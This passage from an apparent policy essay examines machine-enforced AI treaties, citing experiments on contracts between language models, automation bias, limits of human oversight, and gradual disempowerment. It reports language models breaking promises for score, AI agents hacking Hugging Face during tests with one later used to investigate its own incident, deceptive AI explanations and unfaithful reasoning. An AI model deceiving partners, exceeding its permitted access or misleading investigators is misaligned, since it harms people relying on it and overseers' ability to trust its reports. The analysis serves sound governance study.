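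Theory also makes odd predictions about larger groups. Suppose each contribution to a common project costs its maker c and gives every member b. If one of k contributors stops, the others can make it contribute alone for a round as penance, and each of them gets b. If they forgave it and all contributed, each would get kb − c. They insist on the penance only if b is at least kb − c, so

k ≤ 1 + c/b.

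By this reasoning, more people should cooperate when cooperation costs more, and the number who cooperate should not depend on the size of the group. The experiment in *Renegotiation Proofness and Climate Agreements* found very little support for either prediction. A negotiator therefore should not count on a high cost of cooperation to hold a large coalition together.

### Contracts between language models

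None of these players could make a contract that enforced itself, but some evidence suggests that clear terms still help. Casari and Cason (2012), in *Explicit versus Implicit Contracts for Dividing the Benefits of Cooperation*, found that explicit contracts did better than implicit ones in a partnership where both sides had to make an effort and one side controlled the proceeds. Earlier experiments, however, had identified settings where informal contracts work better.

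Automatic enforcement is easier to arrange between AI agents. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had language models play a board game in which two players each cross a grid of red and blue squares. To enter a square, a player gives up a chip of the square's colour, but one player starts with red chips and the other with blue. A player who reaches the goal earns 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over. The researchers told each model to maximise its own score.

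In the main version, the players cannot swap chips. A player can only promise to pay for some of the other's later moves, and can break that promise. A model that has already secured its own path has an obvious reason to break it. Without a contract, the six models broke 32 per cent of these promises on average, with rates ranging from 1 per cent for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for the small Qwen-3-30B.

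Before the first move, the players could also negotiate one of three kinds of contract.

- In a coded payment contract, a judge model turns the conversation into a list of squares and who pays for each. Both players must accept the list, and the game then makes the payments automatically. A player who has run out of the promised chips scores zero.
- In a natural-language contract, the conversation itself is the agreement. The judge rereads it at every move and decides whether the other player has to pay.
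- In a coded points contract, a player that reaches the goal automatically gives the other an agreed number of points.

The table gives averages over the six models and 80 boards. The last column covers a version in which players exchange chips on the spot, so they do not have to trust a promise.

| Contract | Joint score, as a share of the maximum | Both players reached the goal | Negotiations that produced a contract | Joint score with immediate exchange |
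|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 60% | – | 0.81 |
| Coded payments | 0.89 | 79% | 80% | 0.84 |
| Natural language | 0.75 | 57% | 87% | 0.73 |
| Coded points | 0.78 | 62% | 92% | 0.82 |

Coded payments raised the joint score by 0.12 when players otherwise had to rely on promises, but by only 0.03 when they could exchange chips immediately. We would expect this difference if the contract helped mainly by removing the risk that the other side would not perform later.

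The average gain comes from three models. GPT-4.1 rose from 0.72 to 0.88, Qwen-3-235B from 0.66 to 0.90, and Qwen-3-30B from 0.52 to 0.82, while the other three changed by no more than 0.02. LLaMA Maverick already scored 0.97 without a contract, so it had almost no room to improve.

The coded contract did not make the agents more honest outside its terms. They still broke 29 per cent of the promises it didn't cover, and did better largely because they made fewer such promises. Likewise, a state whose machines reliably enforced a limit on training could still be willing to cheat on anything the limit left out.

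### Why the natural-language contracts failed

The judge was wrong about three of the 1,155 moves it approved as covered by a contract, each time because it confused two nearby squares, so its mistakes did not cause the problem.

The players treated their contracts as more complete than they were. On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, both the natural-language and the coded payment contracts covered only about 1.3 squares per player, so the players had to make further deals. They proposed 3.0 further deals per game with a coded contract but only 1.4 with a natural-language one. Models that declined to trade often gave their existing contract as the reason. Both players reached the goal in 46 per cent of games with a natural-language contract, compared with 61 per cent with no contract.

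Wyse and colleagues conclude that contracts that become formal programs work best. But their two payment contracts differed in more than code. Players with a coded contract saw a short list of the terms and had to approve it, whereas players with a natural-language contract had only their conversation. Requiring both players to sign a summary in ordinary English might have helped nearly as much. An experiment with such a summary could show whether the benefit came from the code or from checking what the parties had agreed.

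The contracts also affected who gained. On boards where only one player needed help, coded payments raised the weaker player's score by 68 per cent and did not significantly change the stronger player's. Points contracts were much less equal, and on 39 per cent of these boards only one player was due any points. When GPT-4.1 could see its partner's position, the stronger side negotiated a net 12.9 points, compared with 5.1 when it could not. Automatic enforcement would carry out an unequal deal just as it would a fair one.

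All six models date from 2025, and newer ones may negotiate better. Each model played against a copy of itself, whereas the agents of two rival states would probably come from different developers. Every model except GPT-4.1 played each board only once. The players agreed on a contract before moving, and nothing on the board changed afterwards, so they never had new information that might justify an amendment. Wyse and colleagues warn that precise contracts may do worse where nobody can foresee every outcome, and they leave renegotiation to later work.

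### From students to governments

Players in Cooper and Kühn's experiment could gain 54 units, or about 42 cents, by cheating a partner who forgave them. Punishing a cheater cost about 69 cents. A person might well give up 42 cents to avoid an insult from a stranger, but a government that expected a lasting lead in AI would be very unlikely to give up that lead for the same reason.

In the laboratory, the person who cheated received the rebuke a few minutes later. A government may not feel such a rebuke. A new government can blame its predecessor, and some leaders would welcome a rival's anger as proof of their strength. Cooper and Kühn had similar doubts about companies, where people decide in groups and may care more about their colleagues than about an outsider's complaints.

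A high average rate of cooperation is also less reassuring when there is only one agreement. If two people were drawn at random from the group that could renegotiate, there would be about a 46 per cent chance that at least one was among the 20 frequent cheaters. The group could absorb their cheating because everyone had a new partner in the next round. Two states in an AI race could not change partners, and one successful breach might end the race.

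These experiments are better evidence about how a mechanism can fail. They show that people forgive breaches even when forgiveness makes cheating profitable, that a form can lead people to write useless threats, and that a vague contract can produce worse results than no contract. Higher stakes would not obviously fix any of these problems.

### Varying enforcement and revision together

None of these studies varied both how a contract takes effect and who may change it. Cooper and Kühn's game could be adapted to do so. After any report of a breach, a program would set both players' second-period choices to Low. In one in ten of the rounds in which both players kept the agreement, the program would falsely accuse one of them, chosen at random. The players would know whether a report was true because they could see each other's choices. Different groups would have different rights to cancel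 the punishment and return to High.

| Who can cancel the punishment | Average total from keeping the agreement | Average total from cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 171 | 144 |
| Both players together | 180 | 202.5 |
| The accused player alone, for a price of 70 | 176.5 | 164 |

The second row assumes that players cancel every false punishment and forgive 65 per cent of real breaches, which is how often cheated players kept choosing High when they could renegotiate. Joint revision would then correct every error but make cheating profitable. It would deter cheating only if players forgave fewer than 40 per cent of real breaches. In the third row, an exit price between about 57 and 90 would in theory be high enough to deter cheating but low enough to be worth paying after a false report.

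The researchers would also run each version without the program, leaving the players to impose Low themselves. Half of the groups could chat before deciding whether to cancel, and the other half could only vote yes or no. This would separate the effect of a rebuke from that of a new offer. Replacing one player between the periods would test whether a successor honours an agreement someone else made.

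Wyse and colleagues' board game would allow a similar test with language models. Halfway through, some squares would change colour, so the contract would no longer get both players to the goal. Some pairs could then amend it together, others could leave with a penalty, and the rest would have to carry on under the old terms. Researchers could compare how many pairs repaired the contract with how many used the change as an excuse to escape it.

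## Studies of whether people can still revise what machines enforce

In a laboratory game, a player with the right to cancel a punishment can see its effects, has time to think, and can cancel it by pressing a key. A government with the same right under a treaty may have none of these advantages. Its right is meaningful only if it can see what the punishment does, has time to decide, and can stop it in practice.

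- **Understanding:** the people who hold the right know what the terms do now, which may differ from what everyone expected at signing.
- **Time:** they can decide before the effects become fixed.
- **Effect:** they can carry out their decision without the cooperation of the system that enforces the terms.

The legal right can survive even when any of these fails. Suppose states A and B let a machine rule on whether data centres stay within a limit on training. Either state may appeal a ruling within 30 days, and the two may jointly amend or suspend the rules.

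| Test | What the treaty still allows | How the right fails |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Both parliaments may amend the rules | Nobody can predict which rulings an amendment would change |
| Time | A may appeal against a shutdown for 30 days | The shutdown takes a second, and A's hospitals lose their diagnostic software the same day |
| Effect | Both governments may suspend the treaty | Neither has kept the staff or software to run its data centres without the machine |

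### Noticing that a machine is wrong

People rarely revise terms unless they notice that something has gone wrong, and two habits make problems harder to notice. One is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, and the other is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) looked for both in 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, and in 702 members of the public from nine countries who were of similar age and had also attended university.

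For each of ten aircraft, participants judged whether it belonged to their own side or an enemy's. They had seven or ten seconds to compare three features, such as the shape of the tail, with a guide. In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their own. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI system or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

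In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer by eye, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time, and members of the public 9 per cent. Those figures include rounds in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 and 18 per cent, based on a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI.

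Cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when it was labelled as thoroughly tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not, while the public switched about equally often in both cases. The cadets' response is sensible if the label is true, but a false label could mislead trained people.

The two groups hardly differed in algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent. These figures probably overstate the aversion. The analysis covers 516 cadet rounds, almost exactly the number of easier rounds that had any AI advice, so the "rejections" seem to include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

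The cadets' lower rate of automation bias is encouraging, because a treaty organisation could train its reviewers too. But the study cannot show that training caused the difference. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and AI tools had spread widely in between. The cadets also got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the public, who were barely better than guessing and so had more reason to take advice. However, the difference in automation bias remained after adjusting for practice scores.

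Another limitation, which Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, is that the experiment measured how often people follow a wrong recommendation but not how often they fail to act because a machine gives no warning. When an enforcement machine misses a breach, it issues no ruling for a reviewer to question.

A more accurate machine can make its remaining errors harder to catch. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Distrust can be just as harmful. Petrov was right to doubt his warning system, but in 1988 the crew of the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew overruled it.

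Many governments rely on human oversight to make automated decisions acceptable. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight and concluded that people are generally unable to perform the oversight required. He argued that the policies can do harm by making faulty systems look safe and letting agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for them. He proposed that, before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to show evidence that its form of oversight works and submit that evidence to public review.

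The parties to a treaty could test trained reviewers by giving them a set of rulings that includes deliberate errors. If the reviewers missed most of the errors, the parties would find out before they gave the machine any power over their chips.

### Explanations that do not match the method

A reviewer who cannot check a ruling directly may ask the machine to explain it. Deeks and Hollis (2025), in *Large Language Models and International Law*, tried this by asking ChatGPT and Meta AI whether various rules had become customary international law, which binds states without a treaty. Lawyers identify such a rule by looking for a general practice among states and for evidence that states follow it out of a sense of legal duty.

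When Deeks and Hollis asked ChatGPT what method it had used, it described this standard inquiry in detail. They concluded that it had instead imitated legal analysis by predicting likely words from patterns in its training data, without reviewing what states had done or said.

This conclusion is an inference about how language models work, and part of the support for it is weak. In a separate chat, ChatGPT described itself more technically as a predictor of words, but that description may also be unreliable if its first description of its method was.

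ChatGPT stated that ten countries, including Nigeria, India and Mexico, accepted a rule on when a state is responsible for the actions of armed groups and other private actors. Asked for sources, it gave one link for all ten, to a report on equality for gay, bisexual and transgender people in Africa that contained no evidence of those countries' views on the rule. ChatGPT also stated that Australia had objected to Peru's claim to a 200-mile territorial sea, but withdrew that statement when Deeks and Hollis pressed for proof.

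These were a few conversations with models that are now old, and nobody counted how often the explanations failed. Newer systems can search for documents as they answer, which should reduce false citations but would not guarantee that an explanation describes how the system reached its answer. Cornish and Rogers (2025), in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1’s Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, note that recent work has cast doubt on whether even models trained to write out their reasoning do so faithfully.

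Human judges do not always reach decisions the way they say they do either, and Deeks and Hollis mention critics who have long made this complaint about customary law. But a judge's published reasons can constrain later judges, while a machine's explanation does not affect its later rulings unless its designers arrange for it.

This matters for revision because people amend the terms they believe caused a bad result. Suppose the machine shuts down a weather service's data centre, and the stated reason is the centre's electricity use. A and B agree to raise the electricity threshold, but the ruling depended on how closely the building resembled known AI laboratories. The shutdowns continue, and the two governments have relaxed a limit that was doing no harm.

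Unfaithful explanations could also let one party revise the terms alone. Deeks and Hollis expect that lawyers may come to accept a model's answers as the law, which would give states a reason to publish material online that steers those answers. If a treaty machine learned from such material, A could change the machine's interpretation of the limit without proposing an amendment, and B might never find out why the rulings had changed.

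### Decisions that come too late

People who understand a problem perfectly may still be too slow to deal with it. Their right passes the test of time only if

time to notice + time to decide < time until the effects are fixed

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by American regulators, describes an extreme case, the flash crash. In one stretch of 14 seconds, high-speed trading firms traded over 27,000 futures contracts, mostly with each other, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Before any committee could have met, an automatic safeguard paused trading in those contracts for five seconds, and their price began to recover.

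But after the market closed, the exchanges and their regulator agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes before the worst of the crash. They could do this because the trades were entries in a record and the parties had not yet settled them.

An enforcement machine could borrow both features by freezing a suspect data centre at once and holding the fine in an account for 30 days, during which people could cancel it. This would give reviewers time without letting a cheat continue. The freeze would still do irreversible harm if a hospital depended on the chips, so the parties would have to exempt such uses or keep spare capacity for them.

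People can run out of time to review a large number of cases, even when each case moves slowly. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in which AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face during tests at OpenAI. Three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. According to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

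Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the investigators called a manual analysis "completely infeasible" in the time they had and relied heavily on an AI model. Three people splitting 70,000 items and reading eight hours a day for six days would have had about seven seconds per item. These agents were not enforcing an agreement, so the figures are useful here only as a measure of how much a group of machines can write in a few weeks.

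### Ten thousand rulings a day

In this invented example, a treaty machine issues 10,000 rulings a day on chip shipments, training runs and licences, and 1 per cent of the rulings are wrong. The treaty organisation employs 25 reviewers, who each read 40 randomly chosen rulings a day and catch half the errors they see.

Together, the reviewers read 1,000 rulings, a tenth of the total. They see about 10 of the 100 wrong rulings and catch 5. The other 95 stand, although each was open to review.

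| | Wrong rulings a day | Wrong rulings that reviewers read | Errors found | Share of errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 rulings, 25 reviewers | 100 | 10 | 5 | 5% |
| 100,000 rulings, 25 reviewers | 1,000 | 10 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 100,000 rulings, 250 reviewers | 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 5% |
| 100,000 rulings, 25 reviewers, machine ten times as accurate | 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5% |

If rulings grow tenfold and the staff does not, the reviewers still find 5 errors a day but miss 995. Hiring ten times as many reviewers only returns the share of errors found to the original 5 per cent. To find half of all errors, the organisation would need 2,500 people to read every ruling.

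If the machine became ten times as accurate, the number of wrong rulings would fall back to 100. But each reviewer would then see an error about once every 25 working days instead of once every two and a half. If Lyell and Coiera's finding applies here, the reviewers would probably become less watchful and catch fewer than half of the errors.

Appeals help because they direct reviewers to likely mistakes. Suppose those affected appeal against 30 per cent of wrong rulings and 2 per cent of correct ones. At the original volume, the staff receive 228 appeals a day, can read them all, and find 15 errors instead of 5. At ten times the volume, they receive 2,280 appeals but have time for only 1,000, so the share of errors they find falls from 15 per cent to less than 7. A company will not appeal if the machine has overlooked its breach.

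These reviewers are much better at judging the rules than at correcting individual rulings. If a change in chip design tripled the machine's error rate, they would find about 15 errors a day instead of 5 and notice within days that something was wrong. This is true at either volume, because the accuracy of a random sample depends mainly on how many cases are in it. A parliament may need little more than this evidence of how well the rules are working to decide whether to amend the treaty.

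Rare errors are harder to deal with. If one ruling in 10,000 contains a particularly dangerous mistake, the reviewers will find one about every 20 days at either volume. In that time, the machine will have made 20 such mistakes at the lower volume and 200 at the higher one.

### Depending on the machine

People who understand a problem and decide in time must still be able to carry out their decision. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose this ability even without a sudden takeover by AI. In their view, states respond to people partly because of elections and partly because they need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. Officials and soldiers can refuse orders, and a government that loses their cooperation cannot function.

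If AI systems do the work that states now need from people, people lose the influence that work gives them, even though their legal rights stay the same. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who still vote but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Oversight boards remain, but they need more AI to review the first systems' work. Citizens may be unable to use the law without an AI assistant. The paper compares such states with those funded by oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

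The argument concerns whole societies, but a machine-enforced treaty could create the same dependence on a smaller scale. Suppose the system that checks chip licences also comes to schedule electricity for data centres and clear high-technology goods through customs. An agent built to follow the treaty, as *Treaty-Following AI* proposes, might also do much of the ministry's work. A state would have to replace both the system and the agent to leave the treaty.

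Let D be the cost of replacing the system, in the same units as the earlier race payoffs. A state that leaves on its own pays c + D, where c is the exit price in the treaty. In the earlier example, c was 4 and bad terms cost a state 6, so a state facing bad terms would leave. If D starts at zero and grows by half a unit a year, the full cost of leaving reaches 6 after four years. Leaving then no longer makes the state better off, even though nobody has amended the treaty or voted to raise the exit price.

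Dependence also weakens joint revision, because A and B can agree to waive an ordinary exit price, c, but cannot waive D. If D grows above 6, both governments may know that the terms are bad and have every right to end them, yet still lose less by carrying on.

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios include feedback that reinforces the danger but none that slows it. In them, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas history suggests that people would organise, fight over the technology and sometimes reverse course. Jedlička uses the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door while people decide whether to go through it.

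This is a fair criticism of a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist, and reply that companies enriched by AI would use their wealth to influence governments and public opinion. This shows only that resistance could fail. However, Jedlička also lists lock-in among the social processes that will shape AI, and an opposition movement that won power would still face D. Resistance is much more likely to succeed before a state has dismissed the people who could do the work by hand.

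*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. It argues that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that AI that shared their goals might handle complex problems better and so increase people's effective control. By this reasoning, refusing to hand over decisions could be a grave mistake. The essay also asks why people could not deal with the problems as they emerge.

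A well-designed enforcement machine might make fewer mistakes than the officials it replaced. But an AI system could serve A and B's goals either by faithfully applying the limits they chose at signing or by helping them change those limits, and only the second would protect their right to revise. Dealing with problems as they emerge also requires people to recognise them and to have a working alternative to the machine.

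Treaties might ease the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A state that keeps human inspectors may fall behind a rival that automates everything, so each state has a reason to dismiss its inspectors. If a treaty required both states to keep enough trained people to run the system by hand, neither would lose ground to the other by keeping them. This requirement has the same structure as the original agreement to hold back, and each side could check the other's staff more easily than its algorithms.

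### Assistants that explain the terms

To deal with the complexity, each government could use an AI assistant to read the rulings and explain the terms. This would cost far less than thousands of reviewers. Deeks and Hollis got more than 40 pages of material from such a system in under 40 minutes, much of it useful, and recommended checking its work as a professor checks a student researcher's.

People may be unable to tell a good explanation from a bad one. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, an online experiment with 1,192 people, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that deceptive systems which gave explanations convinced people more than honest ones did, and could strengthen belief in false claims. Judging a treaty is much harder than judging a claim online. Government lawyers would have more time and expertise than the participants,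 but they would also face explanations they could not easily look up.

The Hugging Face investigation had a similar problem. Mother Jones reports that the investigators found their AI tools unreliable at this kind of work. The model they relied on, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the models that had taken part in the hacking. They did not notice it lying in its analysis, but were not confident they would have detected any lies.

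Governments can test an assistant without trusting its account of itself. Officials could read its explanation of the terms and then predict how the machine will rule on 200 new cases. If they predict no better than officials who have not read it, they have learned nothing from it. Before voting on an amendment, the parties could also run the previous year's cases through the amended system and see which rulings change. This would have exposed the mistake about electricity use in the earlier example, because the weather service's data centre would still have shut down in the test run.

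Such tests cover only the kinds of cases that people think to include. An assistant could pass them all and still mislead officials about a situation nobody had foreseen, which is when they would need it most. If A and B used assistants from different developers, each assistant might expose the other's mistakes.

### Rules simple enough to audit

The parties could instead keep the terms so simple that a person can check any ruling with a calculator. This makes rulings easier to understand but leads to more mistakes. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a simple rule gets 3 per cent of cases wrong instead of 1 per cent, but each reviewer can now read 200 rulings a day and catch nine out of ten of the errors in them.

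| 10,000 rulings a day, 25 reviewers | Complex rule | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rulings | 100 | 300 |
| Errors found | 5 | 135 |
| Errors left standing | 95 | 165 |

People find 45 per cent of the errors under the simple rule and 5 per cent under the complex one. But at ten times the volume, 2,865 errors remain under the simple rule and 995 under the complex one. Which rule is better depends on how serious the errors are. Known and fairly predictable mistakes are easier to plan for, and people can see which clause to amend.

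Even a simply worded numerical limit needs interpreting, as with the three merged training runs in the earlier example. If the machine decides what counts as one run, the complexity lies in its judgments instead of the text, and people are less likely to look for it there. A stricter standard would allow automation only where two trained people, working separately, would nearly always reach the same answer. Everything else would go to human inspectors, who would be slower.

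Making a rule simple also does not give people more time to intervene or more power to change the outcome. They can understand a rule completely and still be unable to stop a shutdown that takes one second, or to replace a system their power grid relies on.

### Terms that lapse unless people renew them

An expiry date would end the machine's authority every year unless both parliaments renewed it. If the expiry were built into the hardware, people could stop the machine by doing nothing, without needing its cooperation. This is the strongest of these safeguards on the test of effect.

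The renewal vote can still become a formality. A parliament that does not understand the terms has little basis for rejecting them, and may approve them every year as readily as some node operators in the Cosmos networks installed upgrades they had not read. Dependence makes this more likely. If hospitals and customs offices would stop working without the machine, no responsible government would refuse renewal, so the vote would offer no real choice.

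A yearly drill would make refusal more realistic. For one week, each state would switch the machine off and have inspectors do its work by hand. The parties would learn how large D had become and which skills they had lost. In Gan's model, a secret program needs months to overtake the leader, so a week without automatic enforcement would give a cheat little advantage. If a week could be decisive, the drill would be too dangerous and the parties would have to practise on a copy of the system instead.

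Expiry also weakens the commitment, since either state can end the machine's authority by withholding its vote. If the limits on AI lapse as well, as under Finke's terms, a state that wants to race only has to wait. If only the machine's authority lapses, the limits remain and people take over inspection and punishment. B would then rely on A somewhat less than before, but A would not be free to race.

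### When nobody knows how to undo the terms

If nobody in A's government knows how to change the machine without breaking it, B has less reason to fear that A will change it, so losing that knowledge might seem to solve the commitment problem. Schelling's bargainers gain strength by giving up options, and a state whose officials no longer know how to use an option has in effect given it up.

But B can rely only on what it understands. If the terms are opaque to everyone, B may know that A cannot alter the machine without knowing whether the machine will restrain A. B also cannot be sure that complying will keep it safe, because it cannot tell what the machine will treat as a breach. And the engineers who built the system, or a state that secretly studied it, might still know how to change it while everyone else trusted that no one could.

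Even if the machine restrained both states perfectly, errors in the treaty would still harm the people living under it. Suppose the treaty is worth 3 a year to each state and a race is worth 1. Each year there is a 10 per cent chance that new circumstances make the terms harmful, which lowers the treaty's value to 0.5 until somebody repairs them. If people can repair the terms within a year, the treaty is worth about 2.8 a year on average. If nobody can repair them, its expected value falls every year, and from about the sixteenth year it is worth less than the race it was meant to prevent.

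The governments that signed would have had most of the good years, while later voters, who never agreed to the terms, would bear most of the loss. An exit price or notice period also binds those voters, but they can read it, argue about whether it is too high or too long, and pay the price or wait out the notice if the terms become bad enough.
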